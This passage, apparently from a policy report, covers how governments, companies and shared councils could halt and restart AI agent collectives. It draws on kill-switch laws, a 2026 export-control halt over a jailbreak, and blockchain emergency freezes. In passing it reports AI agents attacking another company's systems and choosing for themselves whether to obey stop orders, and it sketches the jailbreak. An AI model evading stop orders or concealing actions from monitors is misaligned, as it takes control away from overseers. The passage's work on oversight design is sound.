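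Punishment carries over to AI only as a way to deter people. A sentence like Yoon's may deter a future president, and fines or prosecution may deter a manager who hides an alarm, even if they come years later. But an agent may have little to lose, and the threat of shutdown would probably have had little effect on the agents in the Hugging Face incident that volunteered to crash their own runs.

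## Government orders to halt AI systems

In June 2026, the US government took Anthropic's two most capable AI models out of service within hours. It used its power to control exports because no law written for halting AI gave it the authority to do so.

Anthropic had released one of the models, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June. Filters in Fable 5 passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards lifted, and only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use it.

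### Eighteen days under the order

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. An Axios report that Perez cites put the deadline at 90 minutes. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

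The letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and said it had received only verbal evidence of one. The method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this exposed a few minor weaknesses that were already known and that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

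Anthropic complied but objected. It said that Fable 5's testers, who included the US government, had spent thousands of hours without finding a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of request. It argued that no developer can yet rule out narrow jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop almost all new releases. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

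Access returned in stages. In late June, the department allowed Anthropic to release a model to specific trusted partners. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the demonstrated jailbreak, and the government checked it. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

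### Fast but imprecise

The government could act quickly because it needed no vote or court ruling and one company controlled access to both models. But a collective that is already doing damage could do much more in 90 minutes. In the earlier example, 200 agents that each send one wrong payment a minute would send another 18,000 in that time.

The June order was also a precaution against misuse, so it provides little evidence of how fast a government would notice a collective causing harm. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. Officials who relied on OpenAI for information could hardly have ordered a halt sooner.

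The order was poorly suited to the danger. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, so the order barred a foreign security researcher but would have let an American criminal use the same jailbreak. In practice, it also took the model away from people who had done nothing wrong. And it barred Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom may have been among the best placed to fix the model.

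The public record is not enough to tell whether this was a false halt. Most of what outsiders know about the jailbreak comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial reason to play it down. The new filter suggests that officials had found a flaw worth fixing, but it isn't proof that the flaw justified withdrawing a model that, by Anthropic's account, had reached hundreds of millions of people.

The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the basis was probably a 2018 export law. That law lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department had regularly used such letters for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never so broadly. Bloomberg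 Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the order stretched laws on transferring technology to cover the mere use of a model, which raised doubts about whether the order was legal.

### Suspicions of a political motive

Secrecy also made it hard to rule out a political motive. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A lawyer quoted in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful AI Models?* says the label followed Anthropic's refusal to let the department use Claude for autonomous weapons. A federal judge found that the label was probably unlawful retaliation. When the June order came, some observers speculated that the government was targeting the company again.

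The evidence for this is circumstantial, and some of it suggests the opposite. In the same month, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so Anthropic was not the only company under pressure. The government also lifted the order once Anthropic had blocked the jailbreak, as it would if its concern was security. But an official who wanted to punish a company could have sent the same letter, and outsiders could not have told the difference.

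### Seven binding rules among forty

Perez looked for legal powers to halt AI in forty sets of rules from the United States, Europe, China, Korea, Vietnam and international bodies. The rules included laws, technical standards and company frameworks. Only seven contained a binding requirement, whether a public power to order a halt, a private duty to carry one out, or a duty to build in a way to stop the system.

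| Law | Who can or must act | Trigger | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | The deployer must suspend its own use | Reason to think the system may present a risk | No public authority can use the built-in stop |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central agency can require a shutdown | Imminent harm to life or body | The recipient can refuse for "good cause" |
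| Korea's Framework Act on AI (2026) | The science and ICT minister can order a company to end a violation | An investigation finds that it broke its safety duties | Too slow for an emergency |
| Vietnam's Law on AI (2025) | Developers and providers must act, and state agencies can require suspension or recall | A serious incident | Sets no order for the steps of a shutdown |
| China's generative AI measures (2023) | Regulators can suspend a service | The provider refuses to correct a breach, or the case is serious | Aimed mainly at illegal content |
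| China's measures on human-like AI (2026) | The provider must limit or stop its service | A major security threat | Covers only services that imitate human interaction |
| California's AI Transparency Act (2024) | The provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours | The customer removes the system's ability to label its output as AI-made | The system keeps running for everyone else |

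Only the EU AI Act, Korea's older act and Vietnam's law provide for stopping an AI system that is already running. The count of seven in forty makes such rules look slightly rarer than they are, because thirteen of the forty are US state laws on companion chatbots. Without them, the share rises from 18% to 26%. The survey also excludes laws on particular activities, such as traffic codes that let an authority order driverless cars off the road.

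The EU's stop requirement applies to "high-risk" systems, which include those for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring. A collective that only pays invoices would probably fall outside it. Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that a human overseer can interrupt it with a stop button or similar control. Under Article 26(5), the deployer must suspend the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities if it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed.

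The Act's original timetable applied both duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for most high-risk systems, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

The deployer decides whether the risk is high enough to suspend the system, judging it against instructions the provider writes. National authorities can order a dangerous or non-compliant system off the market, but they may first give the company up to 15 working days to fix or withdraw a non-compliant one. The Commission has a stronger power over general-purpose models, which many systems may share. It can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

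Korea comes closer to having a true emergency power. Since 2020, the head of any central government agency has been able to require developers, providers or users to activate an emergency shutdown. The agency doesn't have to rely on the company's own assessment of the danger. But because every agency has the power, none is responsible for preparing to use it, and Perez doubts it would work in a real emergency.

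### American orders and bills

The United States has no comparable law. Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government early access to powerful models for up to 30 days. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. In September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six large technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which recommends controls and audits but does not mention halting an AI system.

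California and New York have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority such as the police within 24 hours. Neither law specifies what the authority should do with the report or authorizes it to stop the model.

The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the US House of Representatives. It covers AI systems that used more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and companies that earned at least $500 million from such a system in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these actions after consulting the Secretary of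 Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but only once one of the following has occurred:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

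A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. Disobeying could cost up to $20 million a day.

This would greatly improve on the June letter, because Congress would define the grounds in advance and receive a report on every order, and courts could review the orders. But while one ground requires ten deaths, concealment requires no harm at all, so a Secretary who wanted to stop a particular company's model might only have to show that it had hidden an action from a monitor.

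Officials would also respond slowly under the bill unless they learned of an incident some other way, because a company would have 15 days to report one. If OpenAI had counted the 15 days from 20 July, its report on the Hugging Face attack would have been due on 4 August, 22 days after the attack ended.

The bill might not have applied to that attack anyway, because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and the agents were taking a hacking test. A government lawyer could reply that breaking into another company's systems is no longer part of a test, but the bill does not define "structured testing", which is a serious gap. *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, argues that the bill is urgent because AI models are already hacking companies, but the three incidents it describes, at OpenAI, Anthropic and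 Meta, all happened during tests.

Lieu and Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July, and the House sent it to a subcommittee. In November, Feldgoise and colleagues still listed it as a proposal, along with Senate bill 5417. They noted that some of the proposals would let officials order a shutdown.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require companies that sell advanced models in the United States to build a kill switch but would let them decide when to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul objected. Paul thought the requirement was so broad that it could affect search engines and medical software, and instead proposed a committee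 to study the risks. Kennedy replied that another study could cause further delay.

Two days later, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order to speed up independent oversight of AI and advance the creation of a kill switch. A governor's order directs state agencies, so requiring companies to build the switch would probably still take a law. California's legislature passed such a bill in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down a model, its training and every modified version under their control, and to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

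Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the federal government have the power to block risky training. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for companies shaping rules to suit themselves. The criticism has some merit, because strict rules on training could protect established companies from newcomers. But the power would also apply to Anthropic, which had already been subject to a government order. Blocking a training run would not, however, stop agents that are already running.

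### The right to order and the means to obey

A government with the legal right to halt a collective still needs someone to carry out the order. In June, Anthropic could carry it out alone because it ran both models. But a collective might use one company's model, a second company's servers and a third company's payment service. Perez found no law in force that addresses the servers agents run on, the processors in them or their power supply, and none that provides for halting a collective at several of these points at once.

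Existing law can shift the duty to act away from the company best able to do so. Under the EU AI Act, a company that puts its own name on another firm's high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, normally becomes its legal provider. The original developer may still run the model, but it then owes the new provider only cooperation, information and reasonable technical access. These duties are meant to help prove that the system meets the rules, not to stop it.

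Responsibility within a government can be just as divided. Trump's executive order gives AI security tasks to five senior officials without putting any of them in charge. According to Perez, none of the five was involved in the June order.

Perez proposes that legislatures let the agency responsible for an AI system give emergency orders to server owners, companies that host models and operators of the gateways that carry agents' requests to their tools. An order would have to name the activity it stops, limit the disruption to other users and give reasons. It would lapse after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was needed. The company could still keep a faulty collective halted after the order lapsed, but an official could not suspend a company's work indefinitely without new evidence. For the order to succeed, all the companies involved would have to agree on a shutdown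 plan before the agents start work.

### Agents abroad and models anyone can download

The June order took effect worldwide because Anthropic is an American company. A business in Paris or Nairobi that relied on Fable 5 lost access to it because of a decision in Washington that its own government had no say in. A country without a leading AI company can block a foreign model at home but can't halt it anywhere else.

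Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so ordering the developer to halt it does not stop the copies. Lieu says the AI Kill Switch Act, as written, would not cover these models because developers can't fix a model that other people have already downloaded and changed. The exception matters because Chinese open-weight models, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, are quickly catching up with the leading American ones.

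| What the agents use | What a government can do | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| A domestic company's closed model | Order the company to cut off access, at home and abroad | Agents that switch to another model |
| A foreign company's closed model | Block the service at home, or ask the company's government for help | Use of the model in other countries |
| An open-weight model on domestic servers | Order the server owner to stop it, if the law allows | Copies on other servers |
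| An open-weight model on foreign servers | Help possible victims block the agents and cancel stolen passwords | The agents themselves |

Blocking does not require control over the agents. Hugging Face shut out its attackers without knowing whose agents they were. China's 2023 rules on generative AI take a similar approach to services from outside the mainland. If such a service breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have other bodies take technical measures against it. Blocked agents keep running, however, and can look for another target.

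The response to the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in November 2008, shows how cooperation across borders can work without legal authority. Antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that manage web addresses worked together to contain the worm. One participant later said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Voluntary cooperation may be enough when everyone sees the worm as a common enemy, but a company that makes money from an agent collective, or a government that benefits from its work, has much less reason to help halt it.

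Chips that work only with a regularly renewed licence would reach further, because they could stop an open-weight model as easily as a closed one. But chips already in use would still work without a licence, and whoever renewed the licences would gain enormous power over other countries. A treaty could decide who holds that power. According to a lawyer interviewed by TechRound, the Digital Cooperation Organisation, an intergovernmental body, agreed in February 2026 to start work on a binding treaty about AI risks, but the treaty is still at the planning stage.

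### The case for giving the power to the state

Governments can overcome the conflict of interest that makes companies slow to stop their own agents, because an official who halts a collective does not lose revenue. A government can also impose the same rule on every company in its territory, so a careful company doesn't fall behind its competitors by obeying. Only a state can lawfully compel a server owner or electricity supplier to help stop the agents when that supplier or owner has no contract with the company running them.

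Regulators, governments and courts stopped 99 of the harmful AI systems in Perez's incident data. Aviation offers a model of how a state could use the power to halt a technology well. The United States grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after its second fatal crash. Regulators don't have to rely only on the manufacturer's evidence for such a decision, because airlines have their own engineers, the law requires airlines to report problems, and independent investigators examine accidents. By contrast, deployers of AI mostly can't inspect the models they use, and regulators are only beginning to learn how to evaluate them.

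### The case against

The strongest argument against giving the state this authority is that in an emergency it would depend on the developer both for evidence of the danger and to carry out the halt. An official would have to learn about the danger from the developer, decide what to do, and send an order back, which adds a step. If a collective does its damage in minutes, the order would come too late, even if the government's power to issue it were well designed.

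The power would also create a risk of political misuse that a company's own stop button does not. A technology specialist interviewed by TechRound concludes from the dispute with the Pentagon that control should stay with the companies. That would avoid political misuse but leave the companies' conflict of interest in place. Another interviewee would give the power to a public body with technical expertise, a clear standard of evidence and court oversight. The June order centred on a technical dispute, and there was no published standard by which a court could have judged it.

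The delay in issuing a government order is a weaker objection when a company refuses to act. If managers know about a danger but would keep their agents running for another week, an order that takes a day would still prevent most of the harm. Political misuse remains a concern, but it is easier to check because a judge can review the company's refusal and its reasons.

Governments also run their own AI systems, and may be no more willing than a company to stop them. Australia's government used an automated system to claim welfare debts from people who did not owe them, and in 2019 a court had to set one of the debts aside. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security halt a company's model, but would give nobody outside the executive branch the power to halt agents that the government runs.

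## Sharing the power to stop and the power to restart

A company may not want to stop agents that earn it money, and a government may halt a critic's agents for political reasons. Sharing the stopping authority among several parties makes the outcome depend less on any one of them. There are three basic ways to share it:

- Any one holder may stop the collective.
- At least k of the n holders must agree to stop it.
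- One holder may stop it briefly, and others must confirm the halt for it to last.

### Five holders and an alarm

Suppose five parties hold the authority to stop a collective: the operator, its cloud provider, an auditor, an insurer and a regulator. When an alarm goes off, each decides independently. If the danger is real, each acts with probability 0.6. If it is not, each still acts with probability 0.05, by mistake or because somebody has captured that holder. If any one of them may stop the collective, then

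- real dangers halted = 1 − 0.4^5 ≈ 99%
- false halts = 1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23%.

If three must agree, the share of real dangers halted is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 68%.

| Holders who must act | Real dangers halted | False halts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99% | 23% |
| 2 of 5 | 91% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 68% | 0.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 34% | 0.003% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | almost none |

The choice of k also determines how many holders a wrongdoer needs to control. Ordering an abusive halt takes k holders, while blocking a justified one takes n − k + 1. Under a 1-of-5 rule, for example, a wrongdoer needs one holder to order a halt and all five to block one. A 5-of-5 rule reverses these numbers.

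Letting one holder order a brief halt that only several can extend avoids much of this trade-off. If any one holder can stop the collective for an hour, and three together can extend the halt to two days, at least one holder will stop it in 99% of real dangers. A false alarm still causes a one-hour halt 23% of the time, but a two-day halt only 0.1% of the time. The average loss per false alarm is about 17 minutes of work, compared with 11 hours if any one holder could order the full two days.

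The hour's pause is useful only if the holders learn something during it. If they repeat their first judgement, about three in ten real dangers will be paused for an hour and then continue. If reading the logs raises each holder's chance of recognising a real danger from 0.6 to 0.9, three or more will agree 99% of the time. About 98% of real dangers would then lead to the longer halt.

A captured holder could still stop the collective repeatedly, for an hour each time. To prevent this, the rules could suspend a holder's right to act alone after two halts that the other holders decline to extend.

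*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) describes a similar mix of fast and shared authority at Liqwid, a cryptocurrency service. If the price data fails, the core team can halt trading within 5 to 15 minutes using a single signature. A separate group of guardians can also order a pause, but only with four signatures.

### When the holders are not independent

These figures assume that the holders judge independently, which they may not do if they share an employer or a source of evidence. Suppose that half the time, a shared influence leads all five to make the same decision. The 1-of-5 rule then halts 79% of real dangers instead of 99%. The 3-of-5 rule halts 64% instead of 68%, but its false halts rise from 0.1% to 2.6%.

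Five managers at one company would be close to this case, since a halt threatens all their bonuses. An outside auditor is not much more independent if the company pays them and supplies all their logs. President Yoon's cabinet also lacked independence.

Choosing holders with different interests can create another problem, because one of them may benefit from stopping the collective. If one of the five is a competitor that acts on half of all false alarms, false halts rise to 59% under the 1-of-5 rule but stay below 1% under the 3-of-5 rule. Such a holder is therefore safer as one vote among several than with the power to act alone. It may also be useful, because it is the least likely to overlook a danger.

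### Halting automated systems on blockchains

Blockchains offer a large record of how shared stopping authority works in practice. A blockchain is a ledger that many separate computers keep in agreement. It can run programs, called smart contracts, that hold and move money without anyone approving each payment. If a contract has a flaw, a thief could empty it within minutes. Many services built on these contracts have a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), in which people who own a token vote on changes.

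The comparison is limited because the adversary on a blockchain is usually a human thief, while an agent collective may itself be the problem. A blockchain also stops everywhere once enough of its computers stop adding transactions, but agents halted on one service can continue on another.

Elem and Talmon collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026. In 601 of these, an emergency halt could in principle have limited the damage, and they count 130 in which somebody used one. They could verify the details of 52 interventions.

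| Who could act | Cases | Typical time to contain the attack | Average containment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few people with keys | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38% |
| A council or committee | 9 | 60–90 minutes | 54% |
| A vote of the community | 5 | Days to weeks | 88% |

The scores do not show that voting is the best way to stop a thief, because the five voting cases mostly concern recovering money after an earlier freeze or after the theft itself. Nine council cases are also too few to show that councils do better than key holders. The differences in speed are more believable, because people need time to reach one another and agree. But the times are measured from the first credible alert, so they exclude any delay in noticing the theft. Nobody noticed the 2022 theft of $625 million from the Ronin network for six days.

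Giving anyone the power to halt also has a cost when nobody uses it, because people may not trust a system that a few others can stop. Elem and Talmon include this as a standing cost:

expected cost = standing cost + chance of an incident × (time to contain × damage per hour + disruption).

Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of a fault that does $2 million of damage an hour, and that every kind of halt causes the same disruption. The expected damage is $100,000 a year if key holders respond in 30 minutes, $250,000 if a council takes 75 minutes, and $33.6 million if a vote takes a week and the damage continues throughout. A council is a better choice than key holders only if its standing cost is more than $150,000 a year lower. Nobody can measure that cost with much confidence, so the formula is more useful for identifying disagreements than for settling them.

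Complaints about centralisation are common but not universal. Elem and Talmon used software to score the tone of 271 online posts from −1 (hostile) to +1 (favourable), and the average was close to zero. Posts about recovering money were mildly favourable, while those about emergency pauses in general were mildly hostile.

### MakerDAO, BNB Chain and Sui

MakerDAO, now called Sky, runs a digital currency backed by collateral. Its Emergency Shutdown Module let its community, as a last resort, wind up the whole system and return the collateral to users. No major service has carried out a full shutdown by community decision during a crisis, so there is no evidence of how quickly it would work or how much it would save. Sky has since retired the module. The main worry was that a hostile group might trigger it, so giving the power to a large community had not removed the risk of capture. Unwinding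 the whole system would also have taken enormous coordination.

In October 2022, a thief stole about $570 million from a BNB Chain bridge, a service that moves assets between blockchains. The validators, who run the computers that add transactions to the ledger, agreed to stop the whole network. Elem and Talmon group this with the key-holder halts, which typically took about half an hour. The halt reduced further losses but also suspended the transactions of people uninvolved in the theft. Critics of such halts object that they give a few validators the kind of discretionary control that a blockchain is supposed to avoid.

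The response on the Sui blockchain was narrower. In May 2025, a thief took about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange that runs on Sui. Validators froze $162 million of it by refusing to process transactions from two of the thief's accounts, while the rest of the network kept running. Returning the money required a change to Sui's software, so the community voted on the change. The Sui Foundation, which supports the network, abstained to stay neutral, and 90.9% of the voting stake was in favour. The money then went to an account that required four of six signatures for any spending.

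Sui's validators could freeze the money before a vote, but they needed a vote to decide what happened to it. The centralisation complaint still applies to the freeze, since validators who can refuse a thief's transactions could also refuse a dissident's. Elem and Talmon cite a survey of 166 blockchains, which found that 16 could already freeze funds and another 19 could add the ability fairly easily.

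### Arbitrum's Security Council

Arbitrum, a network built on the Ethereum blockchain, has an elected Security Council of twelve members. Any nine can change the network's core software immediately. Four members who are captured, absent or unconvinced can therefore prevent a halt.

On 18 April 2026, a thief took tokens worth $292 million from a service called KelpDAO. The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* names North Korea's Lazarus Group as the suspect. Late on 20 April, the council froze about 30,766 ETH (ether, Ethereum's currency) that had reached Arbitrum. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* puts its value at over $71 million, about a quarter of the stolen amount, and reports that law enforcement had provided information about the thief's identity.

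Two days is far longer than the 60 to 90 minutes that councils typically took. One person replying to the council's announcement, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), suggested that a response time of days would be a reason to reconsider either the number of signatures or the monitoring. It was partly luck that the money was still there when the council acted.

The strongest complaint was about the method. The council temporarily added a function that let it act as the owner of any account, used the function to move the thief's money to a frozen address, and then removed it. Robby Greenfield, who also replied to the announcement, approved of the rescue but pointed out that nothing limits this power to recovering stolen money. Others objected that the council had published no criteria for using the power.

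*Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026) likewise warns against treating a narrow power to pause software as equivalent to an unrestricted power to change it. In an agent collective, holders of the first power could only halt the collective, while holders of the second could take it over. Requiring nine signatures makes the wider power harder to misuse, but limiting holders to pausing reduces the harm they could do by misusing their power.

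The council acted again after the largest theft of 2026. On 29 October, hackers moved about $6.36 billion out of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in roughly 20 minutes, according to Martin's *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds* (2026). According to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), the company Tether froze $971 million of its own dollar-backed tokens 37 minutes after the main theft. Another company, Circle, froze $823 million of its tokens three minutes later.

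Each company could act alone because it controlled its own token, and together they stopped about 28% of the stolen money. But about $2.4 billion was in bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer to freeze them.

Arbitrum's council froze about 8,426 ETH and 74.6 million of the network's own ARB tokens. Taiwan's 品傳媒, in *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026), puts the freeze at 8:08 a.m. Hong Kong time on 30 October, about four hours after the theft began. The council reused its method from April, which may explain why it was so much faster. Brooks (2026), in *Arbitrum’s $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks*, values the frozen assets at $30 million, less than 0.5% of the total, and again questions the council's control over the software.

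### Proving who sent the order

Each additional person who can order a halt gives an impostor someone else to imitate. Perez therefore argues that a system should check both who sent a stop order and whether the sender has the authority to order that particular halt. Without both checks, an impostor can order a halt, as happened in *Agents of Chaos*.

Digital signatures can show which holder issued an order. Each holder signs orders with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check a signature but not to forge one. The order should state which collective it covers and what must stop, and include a time and a serial number so that nobody can reuse an old order. Software outside the collective then checks the signature and consults a list of what each holder may order.

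Perez would keep this software out of the agents' reach, so that they could not decide whether a valid order applies to them or disable the mechanism that enforces it. This removes the easiest way for an agent to exempt itself. In the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, each agent decided for itself whether to check a signature and obey.

A valid signature doesn't prove that the key's owner signed, because a thief could have used the key. If each of five keys has a 2% chance of theft in a year, independently of the others, the chance that a thief obtains at least one is about 10%, and the chance of obtaining at least three is less than 0.01%. A thief with one key should therefore be able to cause at most a brief halt. Restarting can require more signatures than halting, because a forged restart could release a dangerous system.

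However, thefts of keys are often correlated. In October 2024, hackers stole $50 million from the lending service Radiant Capital by compromising several devices that held its signers' keys. A council stopped the attack on three blockchains in under two hours, but removing the compromised signers took another four and a half hours. Any group of holders needs a quick way to remove members whose keys are stolen, and attackers must not be able to use it to remove honest members.

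### Stopping at several sites

Perez proposes requiring every party that controls a point where agents can be halted, such as the model or the server running their program, to maintain its own means of stopping them and to use it when ordered. The order can come from a different party. For example, a regulator could order a cloud company to shut down one customer's agents using controls the law had required the company to build.

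How much it helps to share the power to stop among several sites depends on whether any one of them can stop the activity alone. Suppose three sites each have a 90% chance of carrying out a halt, and they fail independently. If any one site can stop the activity, the halt succeeds 99.9% of the time. If a complete stop requires all three, it succeeds only 73% of the time. Agent collectives will often be closer to the second case, because a halt at one site usually leaves something running at another.

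After a theft in November 2025, Sonic Labs froze the suspected thief's accounts on its blockchain within two hours. The thief still got away with 78.5% of the money by signing approvals that let a different, unfrozen account transfer it. More stopping points would not have helped unless one of them could have blocked transfers made through such approvals.

One party's halt can undo another's. In July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Too few hand brakes were on to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes powered by a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air brakes slowly lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. In an agent collective, someone might similarly shut down a faulty server without knowing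 that it ran the program blocking the agents' payments.

The shutdown plan that Perez wants companies to agree on in advance would need to cover such side effects. No law now requires companies that share an AI deployment to cooperate in stopping it. The EU AI Act requires written agreements between the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers, but these concern the help the provider needs to comply with the Act.

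Even a single authority would have to keep in contact with every site, choose the right order of steps and confirm that each one had worked. Several agencies sharing the job would also have to coordinate with each other. Giving each site its own means of stopping is a good safeguard, but somebody still needs to lead the overall halt.

### What should happen when nobody decides

The power to order halts can expire by default without restarting the agents, as long as the rules treat that power separately from any halt already in force. Ackerman's requirement that each renewal win a larger majority would suit the power to order halts but not an existing halt, because the halt would end whenever the overseers could not agree to renew it.

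Letting the power lapse also carries a risk. Balancer, a trading service, gave its developers a fixed period in which they could pause some of its pools of money. When thieves attacked in November 2025, the period had expired for an older version of the pools, so nobody could pause them. The team could still pause a newer version and contain the loss there. Elem and Talmon recommend ending such powers only after a system passes specific security tests, and requiring councils to seek periodic renewal of their mandate.

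The brief halt by one holder raises the same question, because it has to end somehow. Suppose the five holders vote at the end of the hour, and each has a 30% chance of not answering. If the danger is real, each has a 60% chance of voting to extend the halt and a 10% chance of voting to restart. If nothing is wrong, each has a 5% chance of voting to extend and a 65% chance of voting to restart.

| Rule at the end of the hour | Stays halted in real danger | Stays halted when nothing is wrong |
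|---|---|---|
| Restart unless three vote to extend | 68% | 0.1% |
| Stay halted unless three vote to restart | 99% | 24% |

If all five holders always voted, the two rules would give the same result, so the choice between them matters only when someone doesn't vote. Staying halted is the better default when a missed danger would do much more harm than a delay. Unnecessary halts also end once enough holders respond, which would happen sooner if each had a deputy. For a collective that dispatches ambulances, restarting in a limited mode might be safer than either staying halted or restarting fully.

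### Restarting by time limit or by a separate body

The best argument for a time limit is that people who order a halt may never admit that it was unnecessary. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010, the US government banned deepwater drilling for six months. A federal court blocked the ban as a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that exploded. The government replaced it with a second ban to the same effect. A study that Perez cites found that deepwater permits fell by about 71%, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. An expiry date limits this kind of harm, but the six-month ban already had one, and it did not help anyone identify which rigs were safe.

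Restarting agents on a timer, as stock markets do with trading after a halt, would not fix a fault, and agents that knew the time limit could wait for it to pass. The emergency orders that Perez proposes would lapse unless renewed, but they would also state the conditions for restarting and who may certify that the system meets them. These conditions would have to remain in force after the order lapsed. Otherwise, the decision to restart would return to a company that may be eager to have its agents running again.

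If a separate body must approve the restart, neither the people who ordered the halt nor the people who profit from the system can decide alone when the halt ends. Arbitrum's council can freeze money, but only a vote of token holders can release it. The proposal to release the KelpDAO money, Aave Labs, KelpDAO, LayerZero, EtherFi and Compound's *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026), gives an estimate of about 49 days for the process, including 14 days of voting and 18 days of waiting periods after the vote. Some users replied that people with open loans could not wait that long.

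The separation was also incomplete. The companies that wrote the proposal disclosed that they stood to benefit from it, and Aave Labs offered to cover any legal costs council members faced over the freeze. One council member joined the debate as a voter and said their council role in the matter was over. Still, the outcome did not depend on these parties alone. In an early vote, 91% of the voting power supported the release and the rest abstained.

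The delay also gave outsiders time to make claims. Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*, representing people with US court judgments against North Korea, served the DAO with a notice restraining it from releasing the money. The amended *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026) explains that the proposers then changed the recipient to comply with a court order. The forum's list of current votes, *26 May, 2026* (2026), gives 28 May as the end of voting on the new version, more than five weeks after the freeze.

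A body that rarely meets or struggles to attract voters can keep a system halted by accident. When the token holders voted in December on returning the Binance money, the proposal needed at least 150 million votes and had 160.6 million in favour, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). About 7% fewer votes would have left it short of the threshold, even if nobody had objected.

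### Restarting on evidence

Restarting on evidence means the system stays halted until somebody shows it is safe. Given the losses in the tripwire example, the collective should restart only when the chance that the danger remains is below 1%.

Imagine that after a repair, engineers think there is a 50% chance that the fault is still there. They have a test that a sound system always passes and a faulty one passes 10% of the time. If the system passes, the chance that the fault remains falls to

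0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 9%.

If it passes a second test of the same quality, the chance falls to just under 1%, provided the two tests do not miss the same faults. Waiting another week would not reduce the chance unless somebody used the time to investigate.

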